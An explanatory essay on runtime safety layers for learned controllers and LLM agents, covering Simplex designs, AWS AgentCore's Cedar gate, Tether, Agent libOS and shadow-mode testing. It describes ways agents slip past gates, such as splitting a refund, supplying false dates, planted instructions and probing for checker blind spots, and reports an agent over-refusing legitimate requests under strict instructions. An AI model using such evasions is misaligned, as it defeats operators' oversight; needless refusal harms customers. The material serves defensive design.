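Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to verify the fallback controller. At each check, the learned controller proposes one command. The fallback controller, which may itself be a neural network, then produces a plan, which is a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and is meant to end somewhere safe. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the system safe permanently, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If not, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the previously stored plan.

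For the car at 43 m, the plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 s, brake until stationary and stay there. The plan passes the check, so the car accelerates. At the next check, the fallback might return an absurd plan, or fail and return nothing. The module would then use the next command from the stored plan, which is to brake.

The proof assumes that the system starts with a permanently safe plan in storage. At each check, the decision module either replaces that plan with another that has passed the same test or continues with the old one, whose remaining commands are still safe. A safe plan is therefore always in storage, and every command the system carries out comes from a safe plan. The proof requires the decision module and its model of the machine to be correct, but does not require either controller to be.

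This proof would also hold for a module that rejected every plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the learned controller's commands always go through if three conditions are met: the commands always leave the system a way to stay safe, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

They tested the design on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle, all flying towards the centre. The high-performance controller steers each aircraft straight across, which would cause a collision. The fallback is a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks are a compressed approximation of the system's original lookup table, which took up hundreds of gigabytes. They were also meant for two aircraft, not more, so there were good reasons to distrust them.

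With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. The usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet. With the required separation set to 1,500 feet, Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft ended up circling the centre as if at a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to do so.

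The four-aircraft case is a better test of how freely the aircraft can move. Both the networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were safe, but the networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass within 1,600 feet of each other. The aircraft made smaller detours under Black-Box Simplex because its module intervened only when the 1,500-foot limit required it.

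The study is convincing about the logic but less so about speed. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another on the same laptop would be less than four times faster than real time. The system chooses new commands every two seconds, and in that time the laptop could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for the whole group. The aircraft start nearly a minute's flight from the centre, so checking a plan that takes them past each other could take too long unless several processors shared the work. If a check ran late, the aircraft would stay safe on their stored plan, but the high-performance controller would lose control of them more often.

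### Removing an action, or changing it slightly

A *shield* checks the possible actions before the learned policy chooses. Suppose the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake. At 42.5 m from the obstacle, the car would need 42.8 m to stop if it accelerated first and 42.0 m if it held its speed first. The shield removes "accelerate", and the learned policy chooses between the other two, whereas classical Simplex would have applied the brakes.

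Shields are especially common in reinforcement learning, where the usual alternative is to deduct reward for dangerous actions. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers find it hard to set the size of that penalty, and that it guarantees nothing once the policy is in use. A shield can block a dangerous action the first time the learner tries it. How best to include one in training is still an open question. (Neural Simplex, a related design, retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in charge.)

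A *safety filter* suits actions that vary continuously, such as steering or acceleration. It looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the safety condition:

minimise (u − u_proposed)², subject to u being safe

The most common safety condition limits how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the recoverable region. For the car, let s be the spare distance, d − v²/(2b). At speed v and acceleration a, the car uses up spare distance at a rate of v(1 + a/b). The filter requires

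v(1 + a/b) ≤ ks

where k is a number that the designer chooses. As the spare distance shrinks, the car must use it more slowly, and at zero it may not use any. With k = 1 per second and the car at 20 m/s, the filter permits the full 2 m/s² down to 68 m from the obstacle. At 60 m it permits no acceleration, at 50 m it demands braking at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m it demands the full 5 m/s². With k = 2 it would not intervene until 54 m, but would then have to brake more sharply. Passengers would probably prefer the lower value, while the learned controller would have more freedom with the higher one.

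A filter of this kind needs no separate fallback, but engineers must prove that the condition never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver. They can prove this for the car because braking at 5 m/s² always satisfies the condition inside the recoverable region. For a complicated machine, the main difficulty is finding a boundary for which the machine can always satisfy the condition.

### Where the guarantee breaks

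These proofs all concern a model of the machine, and the real machine can differ from it. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The decision module still uses 5 m/s² and allows the learned controller to accelerate when the obstacle is 42.8 m away. The car then needs 51 m to stop and has less than 41 m. It hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, although every check was correct for a dry road.

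Engineers can replace the single prediction with a range that covers everything the machine might plausibly do. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots whose positions and speeds could drift slightly at each step, and the check took about two milliseconds. The range is still an assumption. In their work with one-tenth-scale racing cars, Musau and colleagues predict an opponent's movement by assuming it will hold its speed and direction for a short time, so an opponent that swerves can invalidate the prediction.

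Bad sensor readings have similar effects. If the car's sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by one metre, the car can hit it at about 3 m/s. For some machines, it is unclear what the decision module should do even when it detects that a sensor has failed. The refund desk can fail closed by denying the refund, but Auto GCAS has no equally safe choice. If its orientation readings were wrong, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers decided it should not start a recovery when a system it relies on has failed, which leaves the pilot unprotected.

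The module must also leave more distance when it checks less often. If it could check the car only every half-second, it would have to switch at 54.4 m instead of 42.8 m. If it were designed to check every tenth of a second but sometimes took longer, the guarantee would no longer hold. The stored plan in Black-Box Simplex addresses this by ensuring that the machine always has a safe command to carry out while it waits.

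The module can also switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Suppose the car is 42.8 m from the obstacle, just too close to accelerate, so the module switches to the fallback, which brakes. A tenth of a second later the car is travelling at 19.5 m/s with 40.83 m left. Accelerating from there would need only 40.77 m, so the module returns control to the learned controller, which accelerates. At the next check the brakes come on again. The car is still safe, but the switching is uncomfortable for its passengers, and on other machines it can wear out parts or make the motion unstable. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) prevent this by making the fallback keep control for a minimum time, called the dwell time. Their module returns control only once that time has passed and the next predicted state is safe.

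Researchers disagree about whether filters avoid this problem. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate it by making smooth adjustments. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a weakness of filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the safety condition on and off. Both could be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory may still react to a noisy sensor. But the problem is a weak reason to prefer Simplex, which needs a dwell time to avoid it.

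When a machine has several fallbacks, they can also conflict. An aircraft may need to climb to avoid the ground while another aircraft is above it. Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions. Engineers can build one system that considers both dangers, which finds better manoeuvres but costs much more to develop. Or they can keep the fallbacks separate and have the aircraft respond to the most urgent danger first. This design is easier to verify, but the aircraft may break a less important limit, such as the edge of its permitted airspace.

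Most of the remedies make the system more cautious. A car designed to allow for a wet road, a check every half-second and a one-metre sensor error would have to switch to the verified controller at about 66 m instead of 42.8 m. In busy traffic, its learned controller would seldom drive.

### Learned controllers on real robots

Researchers have recently tried to reduce this caution on small robots. A 2025 system by Jäger and colleagues steers a delivery robot along a two-metre-wide pavement, where it must stay within one metre of its planned path. A policy trained by reinforcement learning drives, and an established path-following method takes over when needed. In simulation and some preliminary field tests, the robot stayed safe and performed about as well as existing methods. This supports the safety layer more than the learned policy, since the usual reason to accept an unverified controller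 is better performance. However, the researchers' main aim was to find a safe way to test such controllers.

Jäger and colleagues' 2026 system enlarges the recoverable region by dividing conditions into small ranges, such as ranges of path curvature, and computing a region for each in advance. A single region for all conditions would be smaller because it must allow for the worst of them. While the robot drives, the decision module assembles the region that fits the current conditions. It can also choose among several fallback controllers, because one may recover from a state that another cannot.

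The researchers tested the design in simulation and then on a physical robot, with a learned policy trained to imitate demonstrations. The robot stayed safe even when they deliberately introduced faults. The decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, so a designer who allowed only the average time would sometimes have missed the deadline.

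The proof covers equations that describe where a wheeled robot goes at a given speed and rate of turn. Those equations were close enough to the real robot's motion in the physical tests, which is encouraging but does not extend the proof to the robot itself.

### Agents that send e-mails or move money

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that include large general-purpose models. The paper is a research agenda and reports no tests, but it points out that a decision module needs an explicit description of the objects around it and how they relate, and that this description is often incomplete in open surroundings. This difficulty matters even more for office agents.

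The car's check works because the car can measure its speed and distance, a formula predicts what braking will do, and a stationary car is safe. An agent that sends e-mails has no close equivalent to any of these. If it sends a customer's home address to the wrong person, whether the harm is recoverable depends on whether that person has read the message, copied it or passed it on, which the agent cannot observe. No formula predicts what the recipient will do next, and no fallback controller can undo the disclosure once the recipient has read the address.

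Stopping is not always safe. If the agent stops after charging a customer's card but before placing the order, the customer has paid for nothing. A fallback for such an agent might have to finish the task or reverse the charge, and either action can fail.

Engineers can still define a recoverable region for the parts they can measure. The retailer might decide that it can absorb up to 5,000 dollars in mistaken refunds before a person reviews them. The state is then the total of unreviewed refunds, the prediction adds the next refund to that total, and the fallback is to pay no more refunds until someone has reviewed the backlog. If the total is 4,900 dollars, the 180-dollar refund for the coffee grinder would bring it to 5,080 dollars, so the refund fails the check and waits for a person. This would also limit the damage from a learned policy that refunded every 499-dollar order.

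The refund limit has similar weaknesses. If two copies of the agent read a total of 4,700 dollars at the same moment, each may approve a 180-dollar refund, bringing the total to 5,060. This is equivalent to a late sensor reading, and to prevent it, the software has to update the total and approve the refund in a single step. The limit also covers only money, so it doesn't help an honest customer whose refund is stuck behind the backlog.

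Another approach is to make more actions recoverable. For example, if the agent's e-mails wait in an outbox for ten minutes, the fallback can delete a bad one before it is sent, as long as a person or a program recognises it in time. When an action can't be delayed or reversed, a gate on the agent's tool calls can check whether the rules permit it, but not whether anyone could repair its consequences.

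## How rules outside the model decide an agent's actions

A language model cannot pay a refund by itself. It writes a tool call, and other software runs the tool. A gate between the model and that software applies rules to each call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a gate as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), this gate works outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent.

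### One tool call, from proposal to log

Suppose the hypothetical retailer runs its refund agent on AgentCore, and the trained model proposes to refund the 640-dollar television.

1. The model writes a call to the refund tool, with the order number and the amount, 640.
2. AgentCore's Gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call.
3. The Gateway works out who is acting on what. In an example from AWS, it takes the user's identity from a login token, the action from the tool's name, and details such as the amount from the call itself.
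4. A rule engine compares this request with the rule set and returns "allow" or "deny".
5. If the answer is "allow", the Gateway passes the call to the refund tool, which pays the customer. If the answer is "deny", the call never reaches the tool.
6. The system logs the request and the decision.

The Gateway can also act before the model proposes an action. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that when an agent requests the list of tools, the Gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always deny. The model is then unlikely to try it.

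### What gives the gate final authority

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) sets out formal requirements for such a gate. It must be deterministic, reach a decision on every valid request, and sign a log entry for each one. No tool may run without its approval. If the agent's identity record has expired, or the gate cannot load its rules, it must deny the call.

AgentCore's rules cover only the calls that pass through the Gateway. If the agent can also run programs and read a file containing the password for the payment company, it can request a refund from the company directly, and none of the rules will apply. The retailer should therefore keep that password where only the refund tool can use it.

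AgentCore denies any action that no rule permits. If the retailer adds a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent cannot use the tool, and someone will soon report the problem. If AgentCore allowed actions by default, the agent could give away credit for months before anyone noticed.

The model must also be unable to change the rules or the facts they rely on. Ordinary file permissions can protect the rules. The facts are harder to protect, because many come from the tool call, which the model writes. For a rule about bulk discounts, AWS distinguishes the customer's membership tier, which comes from a login token the model cannot alter, from the order quantity, which comes from the model.

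Another rule in the same article forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the tool call, which the model writes. A model that supplied a recent date, by mistake or because of a hidden instruction, could obtain a refund on a two-year-old order unless some other software checked the date. Taking the refund amount from the call is less of a problem because the tool pays that amount, so a model that understates it also reduces the payment.

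One remedy is to check the call against records the model did not write. *LedgerAgent* (2026) keeps a ledger of the records an agent has retrieved through its read-only tools, and its gate compares each proposed change with that ledger. Programmers have to write these comparisons by hand. The experiments used 28 comparisons: 12 for retail, 10 for airlines, 6 for telecoms and none for telehealth.

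### The 500-dollar limit in Cedar

AgentCore's rules are in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. Slightly simplified, the retailer's limit looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-desk",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The *principal* is whoever makes the request, and the *context* holds the values from the tool call. The rule permits the refund desk to issue refunds of up to 500 dollars. Cedar also has "forbid" rules, and according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, it denies a request if any of them matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if any permit rule matches and denies it if none does.

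No forbid rule matches the television refund, and the permit rule does not match because 640 is more than 500. The request therefore reaches the last step, and Cedar denies it. Cedar allows the refund for the 180-dollar coffee grinder because it matches the permit rule.

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the fallback controller has to refer the television case to a person. The design in *Before the Tool Call* can also return "escalate".

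AWS's version of this rule contains a small mistake. The text describes a limit of "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing. Testing that amount would reveal the mistake.

Cedar has no loops and no stored state, so another program can translate the rules into logic and prove things about them. AWS uses this to find rules that can never permit anything, such as one that requires a customer to be both a gold member and a platinum member. The program can also compare an old rule set with a new one. In one example, a programmer adds a condition to an exception for limited-edition products. The change allows an order of 73 units that the old rule would have blocked, even though the new rule looks stricter.

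These checks are especially useful because AgentCore lets staff describe a rule in ordinary English and has a language model draft it in Cedar. AWS's *Schema constraints* adds that every rule must fit a description generated from the tools, so a rule that names a nonexistent tool fails before it takes effect. These checks would not show that a limit of 5,000 should have been 500, since both rules are consistent. Comparing the new rule set with the previous one would at least show that the new one permits more.

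### Two refunds of 320 dollars

After the gate denies the 640-dollar refund, the model might propose two refunds of 320 dollars for the same television. Each is below the limit, so Cedar allows both, and the customer receives 640 dollars.

Standard Cedar evaluates each request on its own. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this suits single requests but is a limitation for agents whose work depends on the order of their actions. To account for earlier actions, developers have to write separate software that keeps the history and supplies it to Cedar with each request.

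AWS's Dogwood language adds rules about earlier actions to Cedar. *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that adds up the transfers an agent has requested in the last five minutes, including the current one, and forbids the transfer once the total reaches 3,000. The retailer could forbid any refund that takes the total above 500 dollars. The gate would then allow the first request, which brings the total to 320 dollars, and deny the second, which would bring it to 640.

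The total covers only one session, though, and the software that calls the Gateway chooses the session's identifier. Anyone who can start a new session can start again from zero. AWS warns that a limit of this kind is no defence against a determined caller. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives two further restrictions. A rule can look back at most 24 hours, and changing one of these rules ends the open sessions, whose replacements start with an empty history. (AgentCore can also log what a new rule would decide before enforcing it.)

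A rule can also fail because of timing. Another of AWS's rules permits one transfer per approval but counts the approval as used only after a transfer finishes. Two transfers sent at the same moment could both pass, because neither would have finished when the gate checked the other. The refund backlog in the previous section had the same weakness.

A better design for the retailer would store the total under the order or the customer instead of the session. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar rule for a team budget that adds the requested amount to the team's spending over the past 24 hours and denies the request if the sum exceeds the limit. The engine also records which stored values each decision depended on. The surrounding system needs this record when several agents draw on one budget.

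*Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences instead of totals. It allows a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could begin a permitted sequence. If the retailer's sequence were "look up the order, check the evidence, refund once", a second refund would be blocked, whatever its size. *Sapien* is not fully deterministic, because some conditions are written in ordinary language and a language model judges whether they hold.

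### Tether: when the same command becomes dangerous

A running total works for refunds because amounts of money add up, but preventing information leaks requires a different kind of stored state. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built a gate that records how sensitive each file is and updates the record as data moves. The gate does not yet count actions or add up amounts, so it would not stop the second 320-dollar refund. Like the running total, though, it addresses the problem that the same action can be harmless at one time and harmful at another.

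In one example, a coding agent can read a company's inventory but must not send it outside. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an external site, and Tether allows it. The agent then overwrites the report with the inventory, which Tether also allows because the data has not left the machine. When the agent repeats its first command exactly, Tether denies it because the report now contains the inventory.

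To do this, Tether has to determine what a command does, which is hard to tell from its text. For example, a line that runs a Python script might read a hundred files. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds any network requests. It records the command's system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, and translates them into 11 basic actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the rules permit all of these actions, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

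Every file has a label, and the labels have an order:

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret

Copying a file gives the copy at least the label of the original. The agent has a label too, which starts at the lowest level. When the agent reads a file, its own label rises to the file's level if that is higher, because anything it writes afterwards might contain what it read. A simplified form of the upload rule is

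allow the upload only if max(agent's label, file's label) = Public

with an exception for approved destinations. An agent that reads the inventory can therefore no longer upload even a harmless file to an outside site. Copying the inventory without reading it does not have this effect on the agent, and Tether follows the copy through any number of intermediate files.

The researchers wrote the rule language in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs, and proved seven properties of their rule set for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never leaves the local machine. The proofs cover the 11 basic actions, so they hold for a real computer only if Tether translates the system calls correctly. The researchers also had another model try to evade the gate. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the faults it found.

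They then replayed recorded runs from two collections of programming and system-administration tasks, some of which included attacks. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, Claude Code's monitor, which uses a language model to judge each command. They ran it once with its own rules and once with Tether's rules added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs stopped, of 1,590 |
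|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, own rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's rules | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because it covers only runs in which Tether can trace and interpret every action. This excludes runs that use databases or leave programs running in the background. Tether can block such operations outright but cannot yet follow data through them. Sistla and colleagues also refined their rules by testing drafts on runs from the benchmarks, so the results do not show how well the rules would work on unfamiliar tasks. When given the same rules, Auto Mode stopped fewer harmless runs than Tether.

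Most of Tether's false alarms came from agents editing protected files that their task had not mentioned, and a cautious operator might want to stop those edits anyway. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search of the whole disk. Such a search opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether must treat the agent as having read them all.

Some attacks break no rule about data, such as planting a fault in a program the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other need a model that can read the content.

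### Agent libOS: every condition must hold

Some agents add to their own abilities while they work by installing skills, writing tools and starting other agents. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software an agent runs inside) meant to let an agent do this without gaining any authority over existing resources. For example, an agent might write a tool for issuing refunds in bulk, but each refund the tool attempted would still face the same checks.

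The runtime carries out an operation only if six conditions hold together:

admit = live ∧ capability ∧ ceiling ∧ (rule or person) ∧ budget ∧ primitive

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a request must meet every condition. The process making the request must still be active and must hold a *capability*, a record that grants particular rights over a particular resource. The request must stay within any ceiling the operator has set for the current task. A fixed rule must allow it, or a person must approve it. Enough of the resource budget must remain. The request must also go through a *primitive*, the runtime's own code for that kind of operation, which identifies the exact resource involved.

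An operation must meet every condition. If a support worker approves a refund from an agent that holds only the right to read orders, the runtime still refuses it. Operations that send data out must also pass a check of the data's labels against the recipient's clearance. For some sensitive data, a person can approve a single release, which covers only that data and that recipient.

The runtime checks again immediately before it acts, because a permission may have expired or a file may have changed since the first check. If it crashes after sending a refund to the payment company but before receiving a reply, it marks the outcome as unknown. It does not send the refund again when it restarts, since the customer may already have the money.

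Agent libOS can include a learned classifier, off by default, that examines requests awaiting approval. It returns findings from a fixed list, its confidence, and whether the request looks unlike its training data. It can also abstain, but it cannot approve or reject a request because its output has no field for "allow" or "deny".

In shadow mode, findings cannot change any decision, and the runtime records what would have happened if it had used them. On the canary path, the runtime can issue a short-lived, single-use permission, but only for a fixed list of low-risk operations, such as reading files and comparing versions, and only when all the fixed conditions already hold. A worrying finding can stop the runtime from issuing the permission or send the request to a person. Findings cannot supply a missing condition or make the final decision to deny.

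This "canary" limits the kind of operation rather than the share of live cases, so a refund would never qualify, because it is not a low-risk read. The main benefit is presumably that people have fewer trivial requests to approve. The possible harm is also small, because a classifier that never found anything wrong would only let some low-risk reads go ahead without human review.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 tasks that included attempts to gain authority through new skills, tools, child processes and the classifier. It completed all 33 safely. All 119 effects it carried out were authorised, and it denied none of the 119 permitted attempts. A wrapper that passed calls straight to the tools carried out 29 effects, and one that asked for confirmation carried out 64. Each carried out 20 unauthorised effects.

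The tasks followed fixed scripts, so they test whether the runtime enforces its rules and do not measure a model's judgement. Zhang cautions that the figures describe only these cases and do not estimate the risk in open use. Zhang built the wrappers by leaving out parts of the runtime, so they are a weak comparison, and their results do not show how secure commercial wrappers are.

Removing one part at a time gives a better idea of what each contributes. Without the separation between agents' memory, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorised, compared with 1 of 120 without the rule that a child process gets reduced authority, and none of 118 without the approval check. The other conditions probably caught every forbidden action when the approval check was removed, so these tests give little evidence that the check adds safety.

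In a separate trial with a real model, all 12 runs were safe and completed their tasks. In three of them, the agent had to issue one partial refund through a web page and ignore a malicious instruction planted there. The results are encouraging, but they come from only a few runs with one model. The evaluation's four research questions don't address the classifier's accuracy, so the case for the canary path rests on how little the classifier can do.

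### A bound that does not depend on what the agent learns

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Governed Individuation* that an agent can keep learning after release, and can even learn false principles about what is safe, without becoming more likely to exceed its authority.

In one design, the operator writes down the agent's purpose, its prohibitions and a ceiling on its authority. Software computes a digest of this document, a short code that changes if the text changes, and anyone can recompute it when the agent starts. The agent's memory, skills and model weights can change freely because they are not part of the document. A gate works out the effect of each proposed action and allows the action only if its effect is within the ceiling. The agent can tighten its own limits, but only an update with the operator's digital signature can relax them.

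The main theorem concerns a run of n checks:

P(the agent ever exceeds its ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

δ_A(n) is the chance that, at least once, the gate misjudges an action's effect and wrongly allows the action. δ_impl is the chance that something bypasses the gate through a software fault, and δ_hash is the chance that someone substitutes a different document with the same digest.

Every action that runs has passed the gate. If the gate evaluated the action's effect correctly, that effect was within the ceiling. An action can therefore exceed the ceiling only through one of the three failures. What the agent has learned affects which actions it proposes, but the bound does not depend on it. Mistaken learning may make the agent overly cautious or useless, but it does not expand the agent's authority.

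The proof assumes that the learned components cannot write to the document, the signature store or the gate's code. Engineers can enforce this condition, that the model must not write the rules, with ordinary permissions.

The term δ_A is much harder to control. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that building a reliable effect checker for arbitrary commands and scripts is a problem "not solved here". Their theorem reduces the problem of showing that a changing agent is safe to showing that a fixed checker is sound. As with Simplex, engineers need not repeat the verification each time the learned part changes.

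But the bound is independent of the agent's learning only if δ_A covers the worst actions the agent could propose. Suppose a checker wrongly allows one in a thousand ordinary requests. An agent that learned which requests the checker wrongly allows could send only those, and the checker would fail almost every time. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore not a safe value for δ_A.

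Qin and colleagues tested their checkers with 32 attacks designed to fool them. A checker that looked for forbidden words allowed 75% of the attacks. The strongest checker allowed none. Much like Tether, it follows the program as it runs and tests each effect before it happens. But 32 attacks is a small sample. A checker that missed 9% of similar attacks would still have about a one in twenty chance of stopping all 32, and an attacker may find a kind of attack that the researchers did not try.

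A related theorem covers agents that combine skills. Reading a password file and sending a network message might each be within the ceiling, while sending the password over the network is not. A gate that approves skills one at a time would allow the combination, so the theorem requires the checker to treat the flow of data from one skill to another as a separate effect.

The guarantee also covers only the limits recorded in the ceiling, which in the paper are whether the agent may use each kind of power. An agent with permission to issue refunds could therefore issue any number of them, of any size. The theorems would still hold if the ceiling used graded levels instead of yes-or-no permissions, so the retailer could add a 500-dollar refund limit.

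### A correct rule that covered one service

A gate can also fail because it is not connected to everything it should control. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank support staff. The bank required the agent to have verified authorisation before reading or changing the records of sensitive customers, such as very wealthy ones.

The agent already had a tested, working deterministic gate for this, but it protected only deposit accounts. The developers later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records, and those services never called the gate. Microsoft found the gap by generating test conversations from the general requirement, so that the tests covered every service and not just deposit accounts.

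On 72 test prompts, the original agent broke the requirement 8% of the time. A stronger warning in the agent's instructions reduced this to 6%. Microsoft then moved the rule to a shared point that all the services pass through, and made it depend on a risk field in each record instead of the account type. Violations fell to zero, and none of the three versions blocked legitimate requests.

The new rule also covers future services, but only if they fill in the risk field. Microsoft's published code treats a record without the field as "standard", so the rule does not protect it. A new loan service that left the field out would recreate the original gap. A rule that failed closed would treat the missing value as sensitive, but it would also block some ordinary requests until someone fixed the data.

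### Requests that no field could separate

No such rule could protect the same agent from test users who pressed it to act by claiming unverified authority. Their requests were otherwise well formed, and no structured field distinguished them from legitimate ones. The refund desk has the same difficulty with believable and unbelievable accounts of a cracked coffee grinder.

Microsoft used 120 new test cases to compare stricter instructions with a classifier that could block requests. Both eliminated the violations. The agent mishandled 47% of the legitimate behaviour in the tests under the stricter instructions, for example by refusing customers who had proper authorisation. It mishandled 27% with the classifier, the same as the original agent.

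Microsoft was testing its own products on one demonstration agent, using only artificially generated cases, and it says these cases do not show how common such failures are in practice. Still, 27% is a lot of legitimate work to mishandle, and a test that counted only violations would have been misleading because it would have rated the two controls as equally good.

Microsoft's other toolkit uses no language models in the gate, whereas this one lets a classifier block an action. The two approaches are compatible if the classifier can only add refusals to those of the fixed rules, because the rules then still limit what the agent can do, however badly the classifier performs. But with a classifier, the gate's decisions are no longer fully repeatable.

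## How a shadow run works

A gate limits what the retailer's trained model could do with refunds, but the retailer still has to find out whether the model chooses well within those limits. Shadow mode lets the retailer test this without risking a wrong payment.

### Copying the request

When the customer reports her cracked coffee grinder, software passes the request to the rules and sends a copy to the candidate. An event has to trigger the copy at the moment of the decision. In *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside hospital records, the trigger is a clinician signing an order for a laboratory test. The record system then calls a model that predicts whether the result will fall outside the normal range. The researchers ran 12 such models silently.

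The candidate should receive only what the retailer knew when it applied the rules. If the retailer runs the candidate in a nightly batch on the current order database, and the customer has sent her photograph by then, the database may already show her refund. The candidate would then appear accurate because its input included the outcome. To prevent this, the software saves a snapshot of the request at the moment of decision, and the candidate uses that snapshot whenever it runs. The candidate may also use information in the snapshot that the rules don't use, such as the customer's message and purchase history.

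The candidate's choice must not reach the customer. The safest way to ensure this is to give the candidate no means of acting. If its process has no credentials for the payment service, a bug in the blocking code cannot cause a payment. The candidate should also run separately from the live system, so that the customer's reply is not delayed when the candidate is slow or crashes.

The candidate's choice can also affect real cases through people who see it. If support workers can see that the candidate chose "refund", the retailer is running the advice stage, even if it calls this a shadow run. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow run in which neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the software's findings.

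### What the log holds

The log needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct the case months later. For the coffee grinder, one record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request and time | R-20418, 3 March, 14:02:07 |
| Snapshot | 180 dollars; delivered 12 days ago; "arrived damaged"; no photograph; her message; her purchase history |
| Rules' decision | Ask for evidence (rule 3, rule set version 14) |
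| Candidate's choice | Refund 180 dollars (model version 7, confidence 0.91) |
| Gate's verdict on that choice | Allow, since 180 is below 500 |
| Candidate's response time | 0.8 seconds |
| Errors or missing data | None |
| Outcome, added later | Photograph received 4 March; refund paid; no dispute after 60 days |
| Review group | Candidate would have paid without evidence |

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives a short program for a shadow run on a computer network. For each set of live measurements, it gets an action from the learned policy and one from the production controller. A safety model then predicts the cost of each action. The program saves the time, both actions, both predicted costs and the difference between the costs, but no version numbers, response times or later outcomes. A version for the refund desk could add them:

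```
for each live request:
    snapshot = save_fields(request)
    decision = rules.decide(snapshot)
    carry_out(decision)

    in the background:
        proposal, delay = candidate.choose(snapshot)  # may be an error
        verdict = gate.dry_run(proposal, snapshot)
        save(snapshot, decision, proposal, verdict, versions, delay)

every night, for each saved record:
    add any new outcome
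    if proposal differs from decision:
        assign the record to a review group
```

Recording the gate's verdict shows which bad proposals the gate would stop after promotion and which would reach customers. The check has to be a dry run so that a refund that was only proposed does not count towards the customer's limit of three refunds a year.

Bista's program has the policy always choose its top-ranked action, without random sampling. This is a fair test only if the policy will also run that way after promotion. If the retailer plans to run a language model at a temperature of 1, it should use that temperature in shadow mode too.

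The safety model in Bista's program evaluates each disagreement immediately, which helps when real outcomes take months. However, the reliability of these evaluations depends on the quality of the safety model. If engineers trained it on the same data as the candidate, the two may well make the same mistakes.

### Joining outcomes and sorting disagreements

Most outcomes arrive after the decision. The customer's photograph comes the next day, and a dispute with her bank could come weeks later. The nightly job uses the request number to add these outcomes to the record. They result from what the rules did, so the record will never contain the result of an immediate refund.

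Suppose the retailer logs 10,000 requests and finds 800 disagreements. Some will have technical causes, such as the candidate timing out or receiving an empty price field. Those are faults for a programmer to fix, and counting them would distort any judgement of how well the candidate chooses.

Grouping the rest by the pair of choices makes sense because different mistakes have different consequences. A candidate that refunds where the rules ask for evidence saves honest customers a day but also pays some dishonest ones. Refusing where the rules refund could deprive honest customers of their money. The retailer would probably worry much more about the second kind of mistake, even if both were equally common in the log.

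People then judge a sample from each group, preferably without knowing which choice came from the candidate. They should also review some cases where the candidate and the rules agreed, since both can be wrong. For example, both might refund a customer who cracked the grinder herself but selected "changed my mind" as the reason for the return.

The overall agreement rate is a poor summary. If the rules refund 85% of requests, a program that always answers "refund" will agree with them 85% of the time.

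### Agents that use tools

The refund model makes one choice from one snapshot. An agent that looks things up and acts in several steps is much harder to run in shadow mode, because it needs results from its tools before it can continue.

Even lookups can have side effects. Opening an e-mail may mark it as read, so that a support worker overlooks it. A fraud check may cost money each time, and a link that works only once will fail for the customer if the shadow agent has already followed it. One remedy is to save the results of the live agent's lookups and give them to the shadow agent. If the shadow agent looks up something the live agent didn't, it needs a read-only copy of the data, or the run has to stop there.

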